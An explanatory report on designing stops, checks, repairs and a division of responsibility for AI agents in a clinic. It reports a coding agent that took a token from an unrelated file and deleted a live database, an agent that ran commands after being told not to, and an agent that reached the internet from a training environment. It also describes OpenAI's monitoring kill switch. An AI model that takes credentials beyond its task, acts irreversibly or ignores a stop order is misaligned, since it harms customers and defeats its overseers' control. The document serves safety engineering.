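Buying a better model from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judging model.

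Giving the checker better information helps more. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small models to judge claims with an altered number or name. Without reference material, all three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent: 3.1 times as often for altered numbers and 18.1 times as often for altered names. When the models were given trusted reference texts, all three never accepted the same false claim. The equivalent for the potassium clinic is a checker that reads the latest value directly from the laboratory.

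A different kind of check can help most when models disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with the result of a separate verification procedure. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on questions where the vote was four to three.

Redundant checks can be worth having even when they tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program independently and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet when three programs voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million.

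Ron and colleagues traced many shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The clinic could have the same problem if its rule required a "recent" potassium result but set no time limit. Two checkers might both accept a result from last week, and adding a third would not clarify the rule.

### Comparison with Simplex and insulin delivery

Safety engineers have long worked with controllers that they cannot fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001), a complex controller runs a machine while a simpler system guards against danger. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts:

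- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and has no guarantee of safety;
- a simple safety controller, which can stop the machine or keep it within safe limits;
- a monitor, which decides when to switch from the first controller to the second.

For example, a neural network might fly a drone until the monitor calculates that the next command would take it too close to a wall. The safety controller then takes over. Engineers do not have to prove that the neural network always flies well, but they do have to get the monitor and the safety controller right. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design fails if a fault in the operating system crashes either of them. The potassium clinic's precondition check has the same weakness if it uses the same faulty results tool as the agent.

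Automated insulin delivery is a closer comparison for medicine. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm calculates how much insulin a pump should give. A cap on delivery limits how much insulin a false reading can cause the pump to give, even if the system doesn't detect the error. Many systems also reduce or suspend insulin when glucose is low or likely to become low, and return to a preset rate if sensor readings stop.

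For replacement potassium, the clinic can set a maximum dose per order and a maximum daily total for each patient. These limits are easy to check because they are numbers. But a dose of 30 milliequivalents can be within the limits and still be dangerous for some patients, so the clinic also needs rules about the patient's latest potassium result and kidney function. Even then, an unusual patient may need something the rules do not cover.

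Many of the agent's other actions have no complete formal safety test. Software can confirm that a message went to the right patient and used an approved template, but it cannot prove that the patient will understand it or that the advice suits their circumstances. Similar problems arise in office work, for example when an agent answers a complaint or decides which emails are urgent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats how to adapt safety engineering to language-model agents as an open question.

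*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a related idea to agents' proposed changes to cloud computing systems. Its gate can enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic. Similarly, a clinic can guarantee that no order exceeds a set dose, but it can only estimate how often its checks on the wording of a message will be wrong.

The fallback is also harder to choose in a clinic than for a drone. A drone can often land, but a clinic that blocks a potassium order still has a patient whose potassium may be dangerously low. A nurse or physician has to take over the case, and the clinic needs enough staff to handle a whole morning's cases at once when a circuit breaker sends them over.

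## Stopping an agent and repairing what it did

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to destroy the backups too. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

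1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that a credential did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command with that token, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation.

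The volume held the company's live data. When people came to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's own account comes from an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts disagree on several points:

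| Question | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Anything on Railway, which offered no narrower kind | Anything in the account, but Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace or project |
| Where were the backups? | In the deleted volume | Railway also kept disaster backups at another site |
| What did PocketOS get back? | Data from three months earlier | All of its data |

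Much of the disagreement arose because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. The delete command had also made backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Secondary reports still differ. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", while TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in.

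Crane has a point about tokens even if narrower ones existed, because PocketOS needed one that could change domains and nothing else. Workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab does not describe them as limiting which actions it can take there. A token for managing the domains of a live service probably needs access to the live project, so such a token might still have been able to delete the volume.

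Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong live volume with the same command, and in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the programming interface and to backups.

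When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The agent's account is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what produced the action. The command and the token are better evidence. They also point to a more reliable fix, a 48-hour delay on deletions, which works whatever the agent's reason for deleting something.

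### What a stop has to do

Suppose a nurse notices at 6:20 a.m. that the potassium agent is using old results, and presses a stop button. The button should do four things.

First, it should make the policy gate refuse every new call from the agent and its helpers. Telling the model to stop is not enough. Crane describes an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

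Second, it should revoke the agent's credentials, including any that the agent has borrowed or found. Disabling the PocketOS agent's own login would not have blocked the deletion, because the agent used Crane's token.

Third, the clinic has to deal with actions already under way. The agent may have sent an order that the laboratory has not confirmed, and a request to cancel it may arrive too late. A reply on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's technical help site, describes cancelling background jobs in one of the company's AI services as "best effort", because a job that has started may still finish. The clinic therefore has to check each action in the receiving system and mark it as done, not done or unknown.

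If an agent cannot tell whether an order went through and sends it again, the patient may get two. Software can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to every attempt at the same action so that the receiving system carries it out only once. If the ordering system does not support these keys, a person should check the record before resending.

Fourth, before anyone restarts the agent, the clinic should save its context, tool calls and results, and the versions of the model, policy and tools in use as evidence. In the potassium case, the wrong dates in the results would point to the updated tool. Without those results, the clinic might blame the model and restart the agent with the same fault.

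Work can also build up while a system is stopped. OpenAI describes an outage that began after a circuit breaker paused part of the software that assigns computing capacity to its models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the paused software resumed, all the changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service, causing about 30 minutes of disruption. If dose proposals pile up in the potassium clinic over a weekend, the gate should discard them on Monday or check each against the latest results.

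### How quickly a stop can work

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for stopping its research models halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how this works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests.

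The PocketOS deletion took about a quarter of that time. The comparison is loose, since Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs and not products such as Cursor, but even an instant version would have had trouble stopping this deletion. Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but the PocketOS agent needed only one command, and once the agent had sent it, stopping the model could not cancel it.

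The 35 seconds also leave out the time before anyone decides to intervene. The whole delay is:

time to detect the problem + time to decide + time to carry out the stop

OpenAI's rule is to halt a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In that time, an agent could make about 200 deletions in a row if each took nine seconds. Depending on the risk, monitoring software can pause some jobs without waiting for a person, but it must detect the problem first. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training environment (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

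A fast stop is still valuable against repeated errors. If the potassium agent proposes five wrong orders an hour, stopping it after 30 minutes prevents most of the day's mistakes. If a single action is quick and hard to reverse, the protection has to be in place beforehand, by removing the tool, requiring approval or delaying the effect. A monitor might have had one chance to stop the PocketOS agent earlier, when the agent began searching unrelated files for a token.

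### Getting data back

Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them. They should be in a separate system that requires a different credential, and the agent should not be able to shorten their retention period.

The clinic also has to keep copies for longer than a fault might go unnoticed. The schedules in Railway's *Backups* keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If an agent enters wrong doses for ten days before anyone notices, every daily copy will contain errors. The newest clean weekly copy can be up to seven days older than the first error, so restoring it could erase up to 17 days of work.

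Much of that work would be correct entries by other people. For a health record, it is usually better to use the old copy as a reference and correct the agent's entries one at a time, which requires a log that distinguishes them from everyone else's. Crane had a related problem after restoring the three-month-old copy. The payment system was still billing his newest customers, but they had no accounts in the restored database.

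Delayed deletion avoids most of this trouble if someone notices the deletion in time. A 48-hour window that opens at 6 p.m. on Friday closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before many clinics reopen. Palmer (2025) announced that Replit, another platform for building software, keeps deleted databases for seven days. A clinic could use a longer delay and send a person a daily list of pending deletions.

A transaction prevents half-finished changes by grouping them so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, changing a dose may mean ending one prescription and creating another. An agent that stops between these steps could leave the patient with no active prescription, or with two if it created the new one first. A transaction keeps the old prescription in place until the new one is ready to replace it. But a transaction in the health record cannot undo sending a text message or taking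 a blood sample.

### When an action cannot be undone

A compensating action is a later action that offsets one that cannot be undone. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If the third step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

step 1 → step 2 → step 3 fails → compensate for step 2 → compensate for step 1

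Nowaczyk recommends building compensating actions, time limits and idempotency keys into the connection between an agent and its tools. This is sound engineering advice, although he gives no measurements of how well it works for agents.

The agent's response to the spoiled blood sample, which the laboratory reported two days later, shows what repair might involve.

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
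|---|---|---|
| Halved the dose in the record | A physician reviews the case and restores the full dose | Two days on too little of the drug |
| Sent the new prescription to a pharmacy | The pharmacist cancels or replaces it | The patient has two strengths of tablet at home |
| Told the patient to take less | A nurse phones and checks that the patient understands the correction | The patient trusts the next message less |
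| Wrote "high potassium" in the chart | A clinician marks the entry as based on a spoiled sample | Letters and care plans repeat the error |

Running these repairs automatically in reverse order could cause more harm. If the agent's last step was to order a repeat test, the software would first cancel a test that the patient now needs. Restoring the earlier dose might also be wrong, for example if a physician lowered it the day before because the patient felt dizzy. The software should therefore compare the record with the version the agent left, and should not run the repair automatically if anything relevant has changed. For a drug, it's safer to have the software prepare the repair and a physician approve it.

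Repairs can also fail. If the patient does not answer the phone, the chart may show the full dose while the patient continues to take half. The clinic has not finished the repair until somebody confirms what the patient is taking.

### Keeping unfinished tasks open

If a patient never reads a correct message from the agent, there is nothing to undo, but the software may record the task as complete. Suppose the agent orders a repeat test for a potassium of 5.8 and asks the patient to come in that day. The messaging system reports success, but the patient's phone is off and nobody takes the blood.

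In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, Medda and Gong (2026) describe a system they designed to address this problem. People with dementia often depend on relatives, home carers, pharmacies and several clinics, so requests easily get lost between them. Medda and Gong cite a survey of 88 people whose care was split among several providers, in which 18% reported too little follow-up on test results.

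Their design keeps four kinds of memory outside the model:

- what people and devices have reported;
- the current care plan, including contacts and consent;
- unfinished tasks, each with an owner and a deadline;
- the confirmed results of earlier actions.

A language model proposes the next step, a policy gate checks it, and other software watches for the result. If no result arrives, the task stays open. Medda and Gong distinguish between a sent message, an accepted request and a solved problem. For example, a carer who agrees to check on someone has taken responsibility for the task but has not yet done it.

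When a tool or contact fails, the software follows a fixed order instead of letting the model improvise. It retries a limited number of times, uses an approved alternative, passes the task to a named person, or stops. The first owner remains responsible until the next one accepts. For the potassium clinic, that might look like this:

| Time | What happens | Who owns the task |
|---|---|---|
| 6:05 | The agent orders the test and sends the message | The agent, until 9:00 |
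| 9:00 | The patient has not read it, so the software sends one approved text message | The agent, until 9:30 |
| 9:30 | There is still no reply, so the software asks the duty nurse, Maria Lind, to take over | The agent, until she accepts |
| 9:40 | She accepts and starts phoning the patient | Maria Lind, until noon |
| 11:15 | She reaches the patient, who agrees to come in | Maria Lind, with a new deadline of 14:00 |
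| 13:30 | The clinic takes the sample | Maria Lind, until a clinician has acted on the result |

If Lind had not accepted by 9:45, the software could have alerted Dr Osei, the physician in charge. These times are examples, and a clinician would set shorter deadlines for higher readings. For a dangerously high result, the laboratory should phone the physician on call directly. Medda and Gong likewise use an emergency route that clinicians approved in advance and that the model cannot downgrade.

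An agent can also assume too much from an unread message. In one of Medda and Gong's examples, a pill dispenser has no record of a scheduled dose. The person may have missed the dose or taken it elsewhere, or the device may be faulty. The agent can send a reminder or ask someone to check, but it has no tool for changing treatment.

The design was tested on 18 short scenarios, including a delayed result, withdrawn consent, a repeated alert and a day when no service was available. The full system passed all 18. A simple system that linked each event to a fixed action passed 2, and another without memory between steps passed 1. Neither kept open any of the six tasks that should have stayed open.

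The perfect score is limited evidence for the design, because the researchers derived both the design and the scenarios from the same list of requirements. The tests involved no patients and used imitation tools. The researchers also fixed the model's proposals in advance, so the results do not show how often a real model would misread a situation. The two simpler systems lacked the functions that most of the scenarios required.

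Removing one part at a time was more informative. Without the memory for unfinished tasks, the system passed 12 scenarios and again lost all six open tasks. Without the memory of results, it also passed 12, but it could not confirm that any task was complete and repeated one that was already finished. Without the policy check, it took five forbidden actions, and without the version check, it acted on two outdated records. A clinic with a good policy check could therefore still lose track of patients.

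Handing tasks back to people can also overwhelm them. If every unread message goes to a nurse after three hours, the nurse may spend the day on routine reminders and miss an urgent call. The clinic should sort the queue by clinical urgency and track how long tasks wait. It also should not assume that a relative can step in. Medda and Gong included a scenario with no family carer for this reason.

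### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing all requests when the control system fails makes sense for OpenAI's research jobs, since the main harm is lost research time. But a clinic's patients still need care while its agent is off, and staff may not have time to provide it.

Suppose the potassium agent has 40 patients to follow up and the clinic stops it after 12. Someone then needs to review the results of the other 28, which would take 2 hours and 48 minutes at six minutes each. A nurse with one free hour could review ten. If the clinic cannot call in anyone else, it needs a way to find the ten most urgent patients quickly.

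The list of patients should therefore come from the laboratory or the scheduler, never from the agent alone. If the list exists only in the agent's memory, the clinic loses it when the agent goes down, which is when staff need it most. Open tasks should also be recorded outside the agent, so that a nurse can see who is waiting for a test or a phone call even when the agent, the policy gate and the messaging system are all down. A copy that the clinic prints or saves elsewhere every morning would be crude but useful.

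Stopping everything is not always necessary. In Nowaczyk's example of a vehicle fleet, software can restrict the agent to monitoring, or to reducing a vehicle's power, instead of shutting it down. A clinic can choose a safe state in the same way, according to what has failed:

| Problem | What the agent may still do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The ordering system is down | Read results and list patients who need a test | A nurse orders urgent tests by phone |
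| The results tool is returning wrong values | Nothing that uses those results | A nurse reads results in the laboratory's own system |
| No physician is free to approve dose changes | Order repeat tests within the usual limits | The physician on call handles urgent cases |
| The agent may be following planted instructions | Nothing | Staff take over every open task and check recent actions |

If nobody knows which problem has occurred, the last row is the safest choice, though it creates the most work. The clinic can restore some functions once it finds the cause.

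A sudden stop can also leave a repair or a dose change unfinished. Suppose a physician has approved a lower dose, and the agent has updated the record but has not yet told the patient. Blocking the message would leave the patient taking the old dose. Ordinary software could send the message that the physician approved, without any new output from the model. If the clinic no longer trusts the information behind the change, the physician should review the change first, and a nurse should then call the patient instead.

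Dependence on the agent tends to grow after a successful launch. The clinic may give nurses other work, and new staff may never learn to follow up results by hand. By the time the agent fails, the written backup plan may depend on people and skills that the clinic no longer has. Switching the agent off for a planned morning every few months, with extra staff present, would show whether the clinic can still manage and how long each patient really takes, which may be well over six minutes.

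## Dividing duties among developers, hospitals and clinicians

When the potassium clinic switches its agent off, it needs people to take over the open tasks, look for the cause, and decide when the agent can start again. The clinic should name those people before the agent handles its first patient, because after an injury everyone involved has a reason to remember the arrangement differently. A written division of duties makes it easier to see which duty somebody missed, though the courts still decide who owes compensation.

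### Five questions for each action

For every action the agent can take, the clinic can ask who defines the scope, who can see the evidence, who can refuse, who monitors the results and who investigates a failure. Its answers might look like this:

| Question | Repeat potassium test | Dose change | Message in the agent's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the scope? | Dr Osei sets the limits, and the IT lead puts them into the policy gate | Dr Osei and a pharmacist list the drugs and the largest change allowed | The head nurse lists the topics the agent may write about |
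| Who can see the evidence? | Nobody beforehand, but the log keeps the result the agent used | The approving physician, on a screen filled from the record | The approving nurse, who sees the result and earlier messages |
| Who can refuse? | A nurse or the patient, until someone takes the blood | The approving physician | The approving nurse |
| Who monitors? | A nurse checks a daily sample, and the developer compares clinics | The pharmacist reviews approved changes every week | The head nurse follows up complaints |
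| Who investigates? | The safety lead, with the developer's logs | The safety lead and a physician from another clinic | The safety lead |

The outside physician takes part because Dr Osei may have approved the change under investigation. The developer has a similar conflict of interest and would be a poor sole judge of its own product, but the safety lead still needs its logs and its record of model updates. The clinic should secure access to both in the purchase contract, since it will have little bargaining power after an accident.

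The developer helps with monitoring because it can see more cases than any one clinic. Suppose a fault spoils one order in 1,000. A clinic that places ten orders a day would see the fault about once every 100 days and might attribute it to chance. A developer serving 50 such clinics could see it about every two days if the clinics report their errors.

### Knowledge, time and power

A duty should go to someone with the knowledge, time and power to perform it. Consider the overnight update that made the results tool return each patient's oldest value first. Three people could plausibly have the job of preventing a repeat:

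| Person | Knowledge | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician who approves orders | Can see a result's date if the screen displays it, but does not know that the tool has changed | A minute or two per order | Can refuse one order at a time |
| The clinic's IT lead | Knows that an update has arrived and can try it on a fictional patient | Can hold the update until the test is finished | Can block the update |
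| The tool's supplier | Knows what the update changed | Can test before release | Can correct or withdraw the update |

The supplier should test the update and announce it, and the IT lead should decide whether it goes live. The physician is closest to the patient but is the worst placed of the three to catch a fault in the update. The physician can still check dates in case the other two missed a fault.

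Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* that clinicians cannot reasonably take full responsibility for actions that they cannot observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, though "support" may include it, and time is probably what a busy clinic is most likely to leave out.

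Under this test, people could avoid a duty by staying ignorant. A hospital that never asks how a product fails would lack the knowledge to monitor it. Knowledge should therefore include whatever a person or organisation could reasonably find out. If nobody has all three things the test requires, the clinic should change the arrangement, for example by freeing some of a nurse's hours, or stop the agent from taking the action.

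### Recommendation, authorisation and execution

Research on clinical agents often has the agent recommend an action, a clinician authorise it, and other software carry it out. In their survey of research on health care agents, Xu and colleagues argue that clinicians need to be able to review an agent's work and keep final authority. Dinc and Ardic's proposal on dose adjustments and Medda and Gong's dementia care system follow the same pattern.

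A separate record of each step helps an investigator work out what went wrong. Suppose a patient gets the wrong dose of a blood pressure drug:

- If the agent misread a result, the recommendation was wrong, and the developer should look at the model and the data it received.
- If the screen displayed a warning about the blood sample and the physician approved the change anyway, the authorisation failed. The clinic should ask whether the physician was careless or had too many cases.
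- If the physician approved 5 milligrams and the pharmacy received an order for 50, the execution failed, and the supplier of the ordering connection has a fault to fix.

Mache and colleagues note that an agent may start an action itself, so the clinic has to build the separation into its software. The agent should not have credentials to carry out a dose change that a physician has not approved.

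A professor of biomedical engineering who took part in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) described a system that works this way. It helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. The professor said that it cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and that the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. We can't determine from this one person's account whether five minutes is enough to catch a bad setting.

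Authorisation for routine actions comes much earlier. Clinicians do not approve each repeat potassium test individually, because Dr Osei authorised all such tests when she agreed to the agent's limits. If the agent follows every rule but still orders a needless test, the clinic should question the people who wrote the rules rather than the nurse on duty, who did not authorise anything.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

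The objection to this separation is that the physician who signs may have formal authority without real control. Dr Osei did not build the agent, cannot inspect the model, and may not have chosen the product. If the clinic gives her one hour to review 40 dose changes, she has 90 seconds for each. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, she will be under pressure to approve even when she has doubts.

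*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

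One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a command to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open. The operators misjudged the situation partly because of that light, and they received much of the early blame. A clinician who relies on a message that an order "succeeded" would be in a similar position if the software never wrote the order to the record.

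Lawton, Morgan and colleagues apply the idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that the usual design, in which an AI system recommends and a clinician decides, can reduce the clinician to a "sanity check" while leaving them legally accountable for the system's errors. This design may also worsen clinicians' distress after harming a patient and leave them less able to discuss what the patient wants.

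In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Complex and largely uncharted*, two clinicians who use AI scribes, tools that write up consultations, accept responsibility for reviewing and correcting the notes. This is reasonable for a scribe, because the clinician was in the room, remembers what the patient said and can correct the text before signing it. But Dr Osei may never have met the patient whose dose she is approving, and she cannot tell from a number on a screen that the laboratory tool has changed.

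There are also good reasons to leave some responsibility with the person who signs. Clinicians who expected no consequences might check less carefully. Their review can also catch errors, as in the AMIE study, where overseeing physicians corrected details that the system had invented. And patients need somebody to talk to. One nurse told Mache and colleagues that a patient harmed by an AI system will come to the staff about it, whoever made the decision.

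A nurse can explain a mistake to a patient and help put it right without having caused it. It is probably fairest to hold Dr Osei responsible for the judgement she could make with the information and time she had. The clinic should answer for her workload and the design of her screen, and the supplier for results its tool returned in the wrong order.

Neither argument establishes how often clinicians are unfairly blamed. Elish worked from accident histories, and Lawton and colleagues reason about what a common design could lead to. A hospital could collect better evidence by recording, for each investigation, what the signing clinician could see and how much time they had.

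### What people in health care expect

Two small interview studies add some evidence about how people expect responsibility to work, but they deal mostly with systems that were not yet acting alone.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, people who bring AI into clinics, and users. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers built their categories from the transcripts instead of starting with a hypothesis.

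Participants disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers tended to mean a system that plans and uses tools, while people closer to clinical work often meant a workflow with fixed steps. Nearly everyone said that current systems needed human oversight, and one researcher called them "0% autonomous". A professor said a surgeon distrusted such tools because surgeons "are on the hook" in the end.

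The researchers conclude that this confusion contributes to an "accountability vacuum". A developer can describe the product as just a tool, a hospital can point to the developer's promises of autonomy, and the clinician remains liable either way. They want regulators to make companies disclose how much autonomy a product is designed to have, alongside its marketing claims. For the potassium agent, the disclosure could be as short as "orders tests alone, never changes a dose without approval".

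The evidence is stronger for disagreement over the word than for the vacuum, because the study relied on interviews and did not trace any incident to see who took the blame. Participants came mainly from universities, research institutions and technology companies, and many had technical backgrounds. Patients, hospital administrators and regulators were poorly represented. The finding that no fully autonomous systems exist in clinical care is dated, since Utah announced its prescription pilot after the interviews ended.

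Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026, for 30 to 45 minutes each, and looked for shared themes in the transcripts. Both groups expected to remain responsible for tasks they handed to AI. "The responsibility is still there," said one physician, who did not think it would be possible to blame the AI. Physicians talked more about answering for bad outcomes, while nurses talked more about having to notice a mistake and step in.

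They also expected checking to take up much of the time they saved. Mache and colleagues call this "second-order workload", the work of supervising a system that does the original work. One nurse worried about never being finished, because the agent would keep running after the shift ended. The clinic can reduce that worry by naming who is responsible for the agent at each hour, as it would for any other duty.

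These were mostly expectations about future systems, so they do not show what happens once an agent is in use. The participants volunteered, so they may have been particularly interested in AI. Each interview began with a standard description of agentic AI, which could have shaped the answers. The expectation still matters in practice, because a nurse who assumes that every error will be her fault may check everything twice, and the clinic will then lose the time it hoped to save.

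### Guidance in Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom

Official and professional bodies have begun to divide the duties in different ways. IMDA's framework applies to agents in any industry in Singapore. The American guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health care and technology organisations. In the United Kingdom, an independent commission advised the MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, on AI in health care.

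| Guidance | Developer or supplier | Hospital or other deployer | Clinician or other user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Meet security, data and other duties set out in contracts | Leaders set goals and permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor, and security staff set and test protections | Follow the organisation's rules for using the agent |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Give hospitals evidence that the product works | Oversee selection and risk, control access, keep audit logs, inform patients, monitor quality and report problems to the governing board | Complete training on the tools |
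| UK National Commission | Report on performance, including any decline and new risks, and state its risk controls in contracts | Assess its own readiness, put risk controls in place and share what it learns | Use the product safely, within responsibilities that differ from the manufacturer's and the provider's |

Singapore's framework divides duties within the deploying organisation in the most detail. In the potassium clinic, it would have a director permit dose changes, a separate team test them, and other staff try to break into the system. IMDA also wants organisations to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact when it malfunctions. In a small clinic, though, one person may end up doing most of these jobs.

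The American guidance gives hospitals most of the work. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises the requirements, which include a governance group with clinical, legal, technical and safety expertise, and a plan for responding to security incidents. The guidance affects developers mainly through what hospitals demand of them. A large hospital system can refuse to buy a product that lacks evidence, but a single clinic may have to accept whatever the developer offers. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is also voluntary.

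The British recommendations involve manufacturers more directly. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents disagreed about who should be liable for harm. Patient Safety Learning reports that some chose the professional who uses the system, others the provider that deploys it, and others the manufacturer that builds and maintains it. Many wanted to divide liability by each party's role.

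HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the 44 recommendations the commission published on 10 September 2026, which are built around a "shared-responsibility model". The commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers list the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both sides. It wants to avoid leaving frontline staff with "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", a concern close to the liability sink argument. It also recommends fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

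Under this plan, the government's health departments would produce a readiness toolbox to help providers judge whether they can deploy a product safely. The Department of Health and Social Care would bring health organisations together to make sure patients have a route to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

HTN reports that products outside the medical device rules include tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of these tools to consider what is needed for safe deployment. Much of the checking therefore falls to the hospital, which may know the least about how the tools were built.

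Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* argues that the greatest danger is poorly defined responsibility, and calls for explicit duties that do not overlap. Giving each duty one owner is a good rule, but some checks should overlap. For example, the supplier and the potassium clinic should both test an update to the results tool, because either might miss a fault. Only the clinic's IT lead should decide whether to install the update.

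The government accepted the recommendations on 6 October 2026. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA has promised draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices after release. A plan with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027, so British hospitals cannot yet rely on the new arrangements.

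Developers and hospitals can put some of these duties into contracts now. The supplier of the potassium clinic's results tool could agree to give five days' notice of every update and hand over logs within two days of an incident. In return, the clinic would test each update before using it and report errors promptly. Dr Osei is not a party to that contract, so the clinic should also give her a written list of her own duties and enough hours to carry them out.

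## Legal liability when an agent causes harm

A contract between a hospital and its suppliers does not settle what an injured patient can claim, because the patient never signed it. The patient has to rely on the general law, usually by one of four routes:

| Route | Usual defendant | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's negligence | A physician or nurse | The clinician owed a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and this caused the injury |
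| Hospital liability | The hospital | An employee was negligent at work (vicarious liability), or the hospital was careless itself, for example in setting up the agent |
| Product liability | The developer or another supplier | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury |
| Contract | Whoever made the promise | A promise, a breach and a resulting loss |

An agent's variable behaviour complicates all four.

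A patient suing for negligence must show that the injury would not have happened without the careless act, and that the two are closely enough connected. The second test often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, warns that unpredictable systems may strain rules of this kind. But courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and anyone can foresee that an agent might message the wrong patient. Proving that a clinician was careless is probably harder. The professions have no settled standard for supervising agents, so it is unclear whether a physician is wrong to trust an agent on the next case after it has handled 500 correctly. An expert witness who reruns the agent on the same case may also get a correct answer, which makes the original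 error harder to explain.

Vicarious liability depends on a negligent employee, and an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. If all staff behaved reasonably, the hospital is not vicariously liable. An American hospital may also avoid vicarious liability when the physician is an independent contractor. In either case, the patient has to show that the hospital's own choices were careless, which may require error rates from many other patients' cases.

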